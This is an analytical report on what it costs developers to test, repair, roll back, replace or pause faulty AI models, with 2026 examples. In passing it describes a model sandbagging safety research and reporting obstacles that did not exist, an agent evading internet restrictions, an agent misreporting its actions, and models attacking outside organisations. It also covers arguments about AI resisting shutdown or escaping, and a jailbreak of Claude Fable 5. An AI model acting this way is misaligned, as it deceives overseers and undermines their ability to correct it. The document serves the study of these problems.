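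A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make a bad result hard to interpret. In AISI's hacking test, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. It may have attacked only because it believed nobody would be harmed. That wouldn't make Astra safe, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models mistook parts of a real system for a simulation. AISI had to start further experiments to find out how much Astra's suspicions affected its behaviour.

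More realistic tests would help, but they take a lot of work. For its simulation, OpenAI needed records of real tasks, reconstructed workspaces and a model to imitate the tools. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real run from a pair, that model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. If it couldn't tell them apart, the figure would be 50%.

The most useful way to check a repair is to run the same tests on the faulty model and the repaired one, and measure how aware each is of being tested. If misbehaviour falls by half while awareness stays the same, the repair has probably helped. If awareness rises sharply, the developer may have taught the model to recognise the tests, and will have to pay for different ones to find out whether the repair worked.

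### When the law requires new tests

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. A corrective fine-tune uses far less. A third of the lowest estimate of GPT-4o's training compute is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 60,000 times the rough figure for training on Anthropic's largest blackmail dataset. Heavy post-training could exceed the threshold. Cursor, for example, used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain its base model.

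Under the guidelines, later training by the original developer, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle and doesn't create a new model. The developer's duty to assess and reduce serious risks continues.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies more directly to the original developer. A large frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. In the report, the developer summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and states how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law as passed doesn't require an outside audit. Restoring a version that already has a report should cost little extra, and a small repair may not count as a substantial modification. A new frontier model used as a replacement would need its own report.

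## What does it cost to switch to another model, or to have none for a while?

A developer that already has a suitable substitute can replace a faulty model without training anything. Most of the work is then in the software around the model, and much of it falls on customers, who have to make sure their own products still work.

### The steps of a replacement

If the model behind a company's customer-support assistant starts lying about refunds, the company first has to choose a substitute. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes how a firm with over a dozen business products built on language models does this. The new model must maintain output quality, answer fast enough in every region the firm serves and not cost much more. The best model on a leaderboard may fail one of these conditions. Candidates are also hard to compare fairly. The firm tuned its existing prompts to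 the old model, so a candidate may do badly only because the prompt doesn't suit it, and the firm has to adapt the prompt before it can judge the model.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a procedure for switching to a new model, developed at the software company Tursio. The team runs a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrites the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeats this until every task passes. It then runs regression tests on the application's current workload. If any of those fail, the team adds similar cases to the first set and starts again.

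If the assistant looks up orders or issues refunds, the developer also has to reconnect its tools. The application describes each tool to the model in the supplier's format, and another supplier may use a different one. Even with the same format, the new model may call the tools in a different order or more often.

Caches are much less of a problem. When many requests begin with the same long instructions, the supplier can store the model's intermediate calculations for that text and reuse them. Those calculations depend on the weights, so a new model has to start with an empty cache. But at $3 per million tokens, processing 10,000 tokens of instructions costs three cents, and doing it a thousand times costs $30. An application that searches documents also has an index, but a separate model usually builds it, so the company has to rebuild the index only if it changes that model too.

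Whoever runs the model also needs enough GPUs for the substitute. Suppose a developer serves the old model on 10,000 GPUs and needs 2,000 more for a day while it moves traffic across. At $2 per GPU-hour, the overlap costs $96,000. If the new model uses twice as much computing per answer, the developer needs another 10,000 GPUs, at $480,000 a day, for as long as the model stays in service. A developer that can't get the extra GPUs has to limit use or accept slower answers.

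After the tests described in the previous chapter, the company can send a small share of requests to the new model and increase it gradually. The work differs depending on whether a developer is substituting its own model or a customer is changing supplier:

| Step | Developer substituting its own model | Customer changing supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a substitute | From models it already has and knows well | From whatever is on sale, with less knowledge of how each was trained |
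| Prompts and tools | Its own products, usually with the same tool format | Every affected product, possibly with a new format |
| Caches and capacity | Has to find the chips | Mostly the new supplier's problem |
| Tests | The full set for a release | Its own tasks |
| Move traffic | Can do it for all users at once | Needs a contract, and often security approval, first |

A developer's bill therefore understates the total cost. If 10,000 business customers each spend $5,000 checking their applications, together they spend $50 million that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

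### How long migration takes

The best evidence on the size of these changes comes from *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications whose maintainers moved them to a different model. Most changes were small, with a median of 14 lines added and 6 deleted. The amount of work depended heavily on how the application used the model.

| Type of application | Files changed (median) | Lines changed (median) |
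|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent or tool calls | 5 | 63 |
| Document search | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because the customer's extra training applies only to the old weights, so the customer has to fine-tune the new base model again. This is another reason Lease End, the car-leasing firm, may have been wise to replace its fine-tuned model with written instructions.

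The exact line counts are less reliable than the order of the application types. In a hand-checked subset, prompt-only applications still needed about 7 lines, while each of the other types needed between 224 and 411. Line counts are also a poor measure of testing effort. Only 16% of the migrations changed a test file, and a maintainer who changes six lines may spend a week checking the model's answers or may not check them at all.

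Some software sends every request through a gateway, a layer that lets it change models without rewriting each call. Only 3% of the migrations happened in such code. This may be partly because people can switch models through a gateway without leaving a trace in the code, so the study could have missed the easiest migrations.

*Prompt Migration* reports that Tursio's first migration took a couple of months and that its structured procedure cut this to a couple of weeks, though part of the saving probably came from experience. If two engineers cost $15,000 a month each, the first migration would cost about $60,000 in staff time and a later one about $15,000. The firm with over a dozen products has to migrate roughly every 12 months because suppliers keep retiring models. At $15,000 per product, migrating twelve products would cost it $180,000 a year even if no model misbehaved.

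The 60 days' notice Anthropic promises would barely have covered Tursio's first migration but would be plenty for a later one. A developer that withdraws a model because it is dangerous may give no notice.

### What a weaker substitute costs

A substitute may be worse at the work, though it can also be much cheaper. OpenAI offered GPT-6.1 Sol as close to Astra in ability at about a fifth of the cost. That is a seller's description, and "close" can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. For a customer, the cheaper model is the better choice if

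$$P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} > (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}}) \times C$$

where *P* is the price per task, *f* is the share of tasks the model fails and *C* is the cost of a failure. Suppose the old model costs $5 per task and fails 10% of the time, while the substitute costs $1 and fails 15% of the time. The substitute saves $4 and adds five percentage points of failures, so it is better unless a failure costs more than $80. For drafting emails, it almost certainly is. For changing a bank's payment software, it probably isn't.

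A model from the same developer may also share the fault, especially if the same reward signals shaped both models. Switching to another company's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In 2026, models from four different companies broke into outside organisations.

A customer can protect itself from any supplier's decisions by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that such models trailed closed ones by about four months. This is a small loss for many businesses, because a firm that switches to the best available model every 12 months is already using one that is six months old on average. The gap may be wider for a particular task, since four months is an overall estimate. The customer also has to rent or buy chips and take over safety work that the supplier used to do.

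Users may also value qualities in a model that benchmarks don't measure. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's list of models. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users complained, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmth. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers would get it back. OpenAI had to keep running GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026, six months after trying to replace it.

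OpenAI had rolled back an update to this same model in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users. If people are attached to a model partly because it flatters them, that fault also makes the model harder to replace. A developer could offer a substitute with a similar tone, give users notice and let them try both models. Each step takes time, during which the faulty model stays in service.

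### The Pentagon's seven-month switch

Replacing a model can be slow even when the customer is determined to do it, as the US Defense Department's break with Anthropic shows. Anthropic wanted limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing out the company's products, according to the BBC report in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

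Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said in March that removing Claude was not like deleting Outlook from a desktop computer, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. The data company Palantir had built Claude into Maven, the department's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, then fed them to Claude and other models to help identify possible targets. The department therefore needed a contractor to make part of the switch, and its war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's order.

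The department missed its deadline. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that the Maven part had finished "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the order and more than five weeks after the deadline, an official told the BBC that all use had ended.

There are conflicting accounts of the switch. The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude in the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran, and several said people had used it through Maven. Palantir may have changed Maven's default model while some users kept access to Claude, but this is a guess. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer said the change had no operational impact, though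 Palantir had a commercial interest in saying so. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that such systems are "not just plug and play".

There is also little evidence about how good the substitutes are. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but he was defending his own department's decision. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems. At $100 an hour, the extra time would cost $367 each time. However, the official attributed the difference to the lack of agents and software connections on GenAI.mil, the government's platform. GenAI.mil already offered other companies' models, so losing the connections may cost more than losing a particular model.

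Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whichever company made it. Keeping a second supplier ready means paying to maintain two sets of prompts, connections and tests. At Tursio's later pace and the staff costs assumed above, preparing one application for a second model would cost about $15,000 in staff time, plus upkeep. That is worth spending to protect an important system, but not a minor one.

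The legal dispute has also affected other companies. A California court ruled for Anthropic in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk at the end of September. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors relying on Claude risk breaking their contracts or having to interrupt their services. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). A contractor that prefers Claude for its commercial work may have to maintain a second model for its government work.

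### A cutoff that never came

Cursor's users had less notice than the Pentagon, but in the end they were not forced to switch. SpaceX completed its purchase of the coding tool in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor because it doubted that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service (OpenAI, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*). The proposed cutoff was 12 November, which gave users 76 days, the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI also said, just before it released GPT-6 Astra, that it would not supply Cursor with any new models in the meantime.

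Cursor was well prepared to lose a supplier because it already offered models from several companies, including its own. Its co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). Most users could pick another model from a menu, but some of that 5% may have come from users who relied on OpenAI for nearly everything.

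Those users could have connected Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts and paid OpenAI directly. Chat and some agent functions would have kept working, but autocomplete, background agents and automations would not, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026).

On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement covering the GPT-6 models, including Astra. By then Cursor had become Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says that the deal included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs, but the companies did not disclose the financial terms.

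A customer who moved everything in September would have paid for a migration it turned out not to need, but one that did nothing would have been left without a working model if OpenAI had gone ahead with the cutoff. With 76 days' notice and a migration that takes two weeks, it makes sense to choose and test a substitute early but delay moving the traffic. The preparation remains useful even if the cutoff is cancelled, because the supplier will eventually retire the model.

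### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's customers had no such warning in June 2026. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It also suspended Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards.

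The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change (Fortune, 2026). Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services was to follow as soon as possible, so some businesses waited longer.

The suspension probably caused little disruption for most customers because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few could have built much on it, and customers could return to the model they had used the week before. The same suspension a year after release would have been far more disruptive.

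Anthropic fixed the problem by training a new classifier rather than retraining Fable 5. The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, and Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This switch takes seconds, and Fable 5 still handles all other requests.

The repair continues to affect customers after service resumes, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If it wrongly diverts 2% of a customer's requests to Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 fails 10 percentage points more of them than Fable 5 would, the customer sees two more failures per thousand requests. Most customers may hardly notice, but the classifier could divert a large share of requests from a customer whose work involves security. Anthropic found that all the models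 it tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. If so, the suspension prevented little harm, since anyone who wanted that demonstration could have got it elsewhere.

### What a training pause costs

A developer can also stop work on a model while it finds out what went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026.

| Developer and date | What stopped | For how long |
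|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL training of its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | No end date set at the start |
| Anthropic, August | Training in its riskier RL environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | Early training of its next model | Six weeks, as a precaution |

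OpenAI gives the August dates in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its September pause came after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, and the company said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards. Anthropic describes its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The most a pause could waste in computing is easy to work out. Suppose a developer spends $50 billion on compute in 2026, a plausible scale for a company like OpenAI. Then

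$$\frac{\$50\ \text{billion}}{365} \approx \$137\ \text{million a day}$$

This would make a two-week pause cost $1.9 billion and a six-week pause $5.8 billion. But those figures assume that every chip stands idle, including the ones that serve customers. The real loss per day is closer to

$$\$137\ \text{million} \times s \times u$$

where *s* is the share of compute that the paused work was using and *u* is the part of that share for which the developer finds no other use.

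If *s* is 9.6%, the share of OpenAI's 2024 research compute that went to final training runs, the loss is about $13 million a day. If the developer finds other work for half of those chips, the loss falls to $6.6 million a day, or about $276 million over six weeks. The true share could be higher because developers now do much more RL, or lower because the $50 billion also covers serving customers. Turning the idle chips off saves little because energy is a small part of the cost.

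The scope of a pause therefore matters as much as its length. When OpenAI stopped one kind of RL in August, it could presumably use the chips for experiments or for customers. The September pause also covered testing and tool use by its most capable models, which left fewer other uses for the chips and may have slowed employees who relied on those models for their research.

A pause also gives competitors time to catch up. From February 2024 to June 2026, the median time between changes of leader on Epoch AI's capability index was about seven weeks. Suppose a new model would lead for 49 days before a competitor overtook it. If its developer launches it six weeks late and the competitor keeps to its schedule, the model leads for only seven days. If leading adds $5 million a day in profit (an invented figure), the delay costs $210 million, about as much as the idle chips in the earlier estimate.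 A company could lose much more if it was about to sign large contracts.

After cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI took 50 days to launch another Astra model, almost exactly the length of the median lead. A developer loses less ground by pausing if its competitors pause too. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in August, so each probably lost less ground to the other than the length of its own pause would suggest.

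A developer can also lose first place for a few weeks without losing most of its customers. A business that needs two weeks to two months to migrate has little reason to switch for a lead that may last only seven weeks. New customers and people who can change models from a menu are easier to lose. Coding tools like Cursor make switching easy, which protects their users when a supplier withdraws a model but makes it more expensive for that supplier to wait.

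## How do the four responses compare on the same case?

To choose between the responses, a developer has to weigh a compute bill it can predict fairly well against lost profit and a small chance of serious harm. One way is to put everything in dollars and add it up. The expected cost of a response is

$$E = R + S + T + dL + fN + uH$$

Here *R* is the compute for repeating training, *S* is staff time and *T* is testing. The developer goes without the model for *d* days and loses *L* in profit each day. The fault visibly remains with probability *f*, in which case the developer has to pay for another response, at expected cost *N*. The fault remains unnoticed with probability *u* and causes harm *H*. The developer calculates *N* with the same formula, so *N* accounts for the chance that the next response leaves an unnoticed fault. The formula excludes the original training bill because it is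 a sunk cost.

### An invented case

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that writes software and does office work. Some weeks after release, customers find that it misreports its actions, for example by claiming to have run tests it skipped. Pearl describes a similar fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, but all the numbers in this example are invented.

The final training run cost $400 million and took 150 days. The base model accounts for $370 million and 120 days, and post-training for the other $30 million and 30 days. The company knows which post-training reward signal caused the fault. Its next model is due in 270 days whatever happens, so the comparison covers only that period.

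The company still has its previous version, which uses an older base model and doesn't have the fault. It would roll back to this version while it deletes, fine-tunes or replaces the faulty model, and would lose $200,000 a day because some customers would leave or use the agent less. To replace the model, it would spend two weeks adapting an open-weight model and then lose $300,000 a day. To delete the model, it would erase every checkpoint, including the base model, and rebuild with a corrected reward.

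A corrective fine-tune visibly fails 30% of the time, in which case the company moves on to a training rollback. The fine-tune leaves an unseen fault 5% of the time. The other responses never visibly fail, and they leave an unseen fault 1% of the time, except for the replacement. Its rate is 2% because the company knows less about that model's training. An unseen fault does $1 billion of harm before the next model arrives, mostly to customers who rely on false reports.

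| $ million | Corrective fine-tuning | Training rollback | Version rollback | Replacement | Deletion and rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Staff | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 10 |
| Testing | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Lost profit | 2 (10 days) | 6 (30 days) | 54 (270 days) | 79.6 (270 days) | 30 (150 days) |
| Cost of carrying it out | 3 | 40 | 54.5 | 84.6 | 442 |
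| Visible failure | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unseen fault | 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Expected cost | 68 | 50 | 64.5 | 104.6 | 452 |

The fine-tune is the cheapest response to carry out, but most of its expected cost comes from the 5% chance of an unseen fault. The training rollback costs 13 times as much to carry out, yet its total expected cost is $18 million lower. The version rollback needs only half a million dollars of work, but serving a slightly worse product for nine months costs $54 million. Replacement makes little sense while the company has a better model of its own to serve. Deletion costs $402 million more than the training rollback and is no more likely to remove the fault.

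### Where the ranking turns

The fine-tune and the training rollback have the same expected cost when the harm is

$$H^* = \frac{(1-f)\,C_{\text{rollback}} - C_{\text{tune}}}{u_{\text{tune}} - (1-f)\,u_{\text{rollback}}} = \frac{0.7 \times 40 - 3}{0.05 - 0.7 \times 0.01} \approx 581$$

or about $580 million, where each *C* is the cost of carrying out the response. If an unseen fault would do less harm than that, the company should try the fine-tune first. At $100 million, for example, the fine-tune has an expected cost of about $20 million and the training rollback $41 million. At $10 billion, the fine-tune's expected cost is $545 million, slightly more than the $542 million for deleting everything and starting again.

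Doubling the price of the fine-tune to $6 million lowers the break-even harm only to about $510 million. The chance of an unseen fault matters much more. At 2% the break-even harm rises to $1.9 billion, and at 10% it falls to about $270 million. The company may therefore gain more from extra testing than from a cheaper repair. If another $10 million of testing halved the 5% chance, the fine-tune's expected cost would fall from $68 million to $53 million, almost as low as the training rollback's.

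The chance of an unseen fault is also the hardest number to estimate. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra extensively, but its researchers later noticed that when the model worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's monitors had not flagged this as misbehaviour. In matched coding tasks, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as work on capabilities. OpenAI has no evidence that the model was holding back strategically. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it makes 5% look possible for a fault that leaves few traces.

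The version rollback has a lower expected cost than the training rollback if the next model is less than about 197 days away. OpenAI took 50 days to launch another Astra after cancelling GPT-6.1. If the next model were due that soon, the version rollback would have an expected cost of only $20.5 million. The company would then do best to serve the old version and work on keeping the fault out of the new one.

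### Three harder versions of the case

The invented company is lucky that it knows where the fault came from, found it early and has a decent model to fall back on. The next table changes one of these conditions at a time and keeps the harm at $1 billion. If the fine-tune visibly fails, the company moves on to the cheapest of the other responses.

| Expected cost, $ million | Original case | Fault from pretraining | Found a year late | No earlier version |
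|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective fine-tuning | 68 | 142 | 96 | 153 |
| Training rollback | 50 | 250 | 188 | 194 |
| Version rollback | 65 | 65 | 281 | not available |
| Replacement | 105 | 105 | 116 | 172 |
| Deletion and rebuild | 452 | 452 | 686 | 1,172 |

In the pretraining case, bad data entered halfway through the training of the base model. Rolling back now takes 90 days and costs $240 million, of which $215 million is for repeated training and $25 million is for staff, tests and lost profit. Fine-tuning is also less likely to remove a habit learned so early, so its chance of visible failure rises to 60% and its chance of leaving an unseen fault to 10%. The best response is to serve the previous version, but only because it has a different base model. If the two shared a base, the previous version might have the fault too.

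When the company finds the fault a year late, it has already built four updates on the faulty model, at $20 million each. A training rollback has to repeat those updates too, which takes 60 days and $6 million of staff time. A rebuild also has to repeat them, which adds 30 days and $4 million of staff time. The last sound version is now so old that serving it loses $1 million a day. Fine-tuning becomes the best choice, and stays better than replacement until the harm reaches about $1.6 billion. The open-weight model is also a much better stopgap than the company's own old version, assuming open models have kept up with the market. Harm from the first year doesn't affect the ranking, however bad it was, because it has already happened.

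If the company has no earlier version worth serving, it loses $5 million in profit for every day without a model. Speed then matters most, and fine-tuning is the best response because it takes only ten days. The technical work still costs $1 million, but the lost profit comes to $50 million. The company will be tempted to keep the faulty model in service during the repair, which saves the profit but lets the harm continue.

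### Why responses come in sequence

A company can combine responses. If it has no earlier version to restore, it could adapt the open-weight model as a stopgap while it redoes the post-training. Customers would go without a model for 14 days instead of 30, and the expected cost would be about $124 million, less than for any single response in the table.

Engineers have studied how to order repairs for much simpler machines. Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, consider a broken device, such as a printer, with exactly one faulty part. If repair *i* costs *C*ᵢ and has a chance *p*ᵢ of being the one that works, trying the repairs in order has an expected cost of

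$$C_1 + (1-p_1)\,C_2 + (1-p_1-p_2)\,C_3 + \dots$$

Swapping the first two repairs saves money only if the second has a higher ratio of *p* to *C*. The cheapest order therefore runs from the highest chance of success per dollar to the lowest.

Under this rule, the company should always start with the fine-tune. Its 65% chance of success for $3 million gives nearly nine times the chance of success per dollar of the training rollback, which has a 99% chance for $40 million. But Breese and Heckerman assume that the repairer can see after each attempt whether the device works. That is reasonable for a printer, but a model that misreports its actions may seem repaired when it isn't. The rule is safe for faults that are easy to see, such as frequent mentions of goblins, and gets worse as the harm from an unseen fault grows.

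Their method can also be used to estimate how much a diagnostic test is worth. Suppose the company isn't sure where the misreporting began, and thinks there is an 80% chance that it came from post-training and a 20% chance that it came from pretraining. If the company returns to the base model and redoes post-training without testing first, it spends $40 million and has a 20% chance of having to serve the previous version anyway. The expected cost is $61 million. If it first pays $500,000 for a test that reliably finds the source, the expected cost falls to about $53 million. Real tests are less reliable, but even a mediocre one could save more than it costs.

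Breese and Heckerman allow for a "service call", which repairs any fault for a fixed charge. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a complete rebuild, but this repairs the fault only if the company knows what to change.

The first step is usually containment. OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's flattery by patching the prompt and restoring the previous version before it had a lasting repair. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a toolkit of responses for models that turn out to be dangerous after release, drawing on cybersecurity, where companies commonly plan their response before an incident. An early-stage forum proposal, *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, puts preserving evidence first, before anyone's preferred explanation becomes the official one.

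Containment has to limit use by the company's own staff too. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risk, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If employees keep using the faulty agent to write the company's software, its false reports can still do damage.

Once the previous version is in service, each day of investigation costs the company $200,000 instead of $5 million. It can afford to find the cause, try a fine-tune if the likely harm is small enough, and go back to an earlier checkpoint if that fails. Deletion should come last because it rules out the other options. If the company erased everything on the first day and then found that one reward signal was at fault, it would have to pay $442 million for a repair that could have cost $40 million.

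### Does a low cost make the threat to act credible?

A developer's promise to withdraw or retrain any model that misbehaves is easier to believe if keeping it would cost the developer less than breaking it. When a response costs little compared with the harm it prevents, the developer has a selfish reason to act even if nobody enforces the promise.

The developer can also act on weaker evidence when the response costs less. Suppose the fault, if real, would cause $100 million of harm. Putting the previous version back for a week while engineers investigate costs $1.9 million, so it is worthwhile if there is more than about a 2% chance that the fault is real. A $40 million training rollback is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 40%. If the developer's only option were to delete the model and rebuild it for $442 million, doing so would cost more than the harm even if the fault were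 certain.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers future AI systems that match human abilities and pursue long-term goals. It predicts that companies will turn off or reprogram such a system even if its goals differ only somewhat from its owner's, because a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. This argument depends on a better replacement being available at a reasonable price, so the cost of each response matters.

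But Salib and Goldstein don't think this makes people safer. A system that expects its owner to switch it off has a strong reason to resist, and threatening it with further punishment does little to deter it. If a model has a 90% chance of being replaced within a year when it behaves perfectly and a 95% chance when it misbehaves, misbehaving raises its risk by only five percentage points. Making replacement cheaper could weaken the threat further, because developers would also replace well-behaved models sooner.

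This matters only for a model that plans ahead and cares what happens to it. Success at controlling weaker systems may be poor evidence that a developer can control such a model. *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a satirical story, illustrates this with a demon who plans to give ten million human servants super-strength and isn't worried about a revolt because beatings have always worked so far. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that a sufficiently capable AI would hide its plans until it could escape. Even an easy shutdown doesn't help once copies are running on someone else's computers.

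The threat is more useful as a promise to customers and governments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares AI companies' published policies and lists conditions for halting deployment among the elements they share. Those conditions mostly concern dangerous capabilities, so a model that lies about its work but isn't especially dangerous might not meet them. The public has to rely more on the developer's own incentives to address that kind of fault.

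### Why a developer might still not act, or not do enough

Fine-tuning, the cheapest response, may leave the cause of the misbehaviour in place. OpenAI warns that training a model not to scheme could teach it to scheme more carefully and covertly. A developer that responds to every fault with a quick fine-tune can truthfully say that it always acts, and still have a model with the same bad tendencies. A promise to act on every fault would be more convincing if it also covered the result, for example by requiring the repaired model to pass tests that an outside organisation keeps secret.

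Lost profit can also deter a company from making an inexpensive repair. If the invented company has no earlier version to serve, the fine-tune costs only $1 million, but the company gives up $50 million in profit during the work. Suppose it expects to bear 5% of the $1 billion harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, while other people bear the rest. Leaving the fault alone would then cost it $50 million, against $51 million for the fine-tune, so it would do nothing, even though a repair would be far better for everyone together. If it could serve an earlier version during the work, fine-tuning would be the less expensive choice, because carrying it out would cost $3 million and the expected total, including the risk of failure, would be under $20 million.

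If Anyone Builds It argues that when AI companies observed models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident and kept the models online. Some of the reasons may have been good, since a model that misbehaves in a contrived test may never do so in ordinary use, but the companies were judging evidence against products that earned them money.

There are now counterexamples. OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Exame reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays for safety, and that staff have discussed keeping some future models inside the companies or halting the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has adopted either measure as a rule for its whole next generation of models. OpenAI also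 had an easier choice than the company with no fallback, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. It gave up only the extra revenue from an improved model. A stronger test would be whether a developer withdraws its best-selling model when it has nothing comparable to offer.

Competition makes such a withdrawal less likely. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* argues that even if AI were technically easy to control, serious problems of competition and coordination would remain. A developer that expects its rivals to keep selling models with similar faults can expect to lose customers by withdrawing its own, and those customers may be no safer with a rival's model.

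### Do managers honour sunk costs?

Managers may find it hard to ignore the $400 million the company has already spent on its model. Mergers provide good evidence of this. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studies deals in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises after the companies sign a binding agreement, the buyer ends up paying more for the same business. This increase in price is close to random, so it is unlikely to reflect how good the business is.

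Buyers that happened to pay more were less likely to sell the business later. The rate of such sales was 8% to 9% lower when the cost was near the top quarter of the range than when it was near the bottom quarter. Guenzel's results fit the idea that the manager who made the purchase is the one who struggles to let it go. He told Knowledge at Wharton that professors always teach students to ignore sunk costs in their first economics or finance class, so ignorance of the principle probably doesn't explain the pattern.

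In a laboratory experiment with real incentives, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022, *Sunk cost in investment decisions*) found the opposite of the usual sunk cost bias. The more people had invested at first, the less likely they were to continue. The usual bias appeared only when the researchers asked about hypothetical situations. They suggest that people who dislike risk and losses become more cautious after a large outlay. A manager who reacts this way might refuse to spend another $40 million on a worthwhile training rollback because the project has already cost $400 million.

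Neither study covered AI developers. Guenzel's evidence is probably more relevant, because it concerns executives making large decisions for real companies, but an effect of 8% to 9% is modest. The effect would matter most when the right response is to shelve the whole model. In the original case, the best response keeps the $370 million base model, so managers would give up little of what they spent. In the pretraining case, the company should shelve the model and serve the previous version, at an expected cost of $65 million compared with $142 million for the fine-tune. Managers would make the wrong choice if they counted just 19% of the original $400 million as a further loss from shelving the model. The company could reduce this risk by giving the decision to someone who didn't approve the training run.

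## Which of these costs fall as checkpointing and training pipelines mature?

Compute for repeating old training made up $30 million of the $50 million expected cost of the hypothetical company's training rollback. Developers can reduce this compute cost by saving more checkpoints and organising training so that they can reuse more of it, but neither step does much to reduce the cost of a fault that nobody notices.

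### What a checkpoint holds and what it costs to keep

To continue a training run as though it had never stopped, a developer needs the weights, the optimizer state, the current learning rate and the run's position in the training data. Without the position, the run would repeat some text and skip other text. For RL, the developer also needs the reward signals and practice tasks as they were when the run stopped, because training with a changed reward would produce a different model.

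A model with a trillion 16-bit (2-byte) weights takes up 2 terabytes. Storing it costs $40 a month at a typical cloud list price of about $20 per terabyte. A full checkpoint also includes the optimizer state, which is larger. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, often at 4 bytes each, and the training software usually keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of the weight too. That brings the total to 14 bytes per weight, so a full checkpoint takes up 14 terabytes and costs $280 a month to store.

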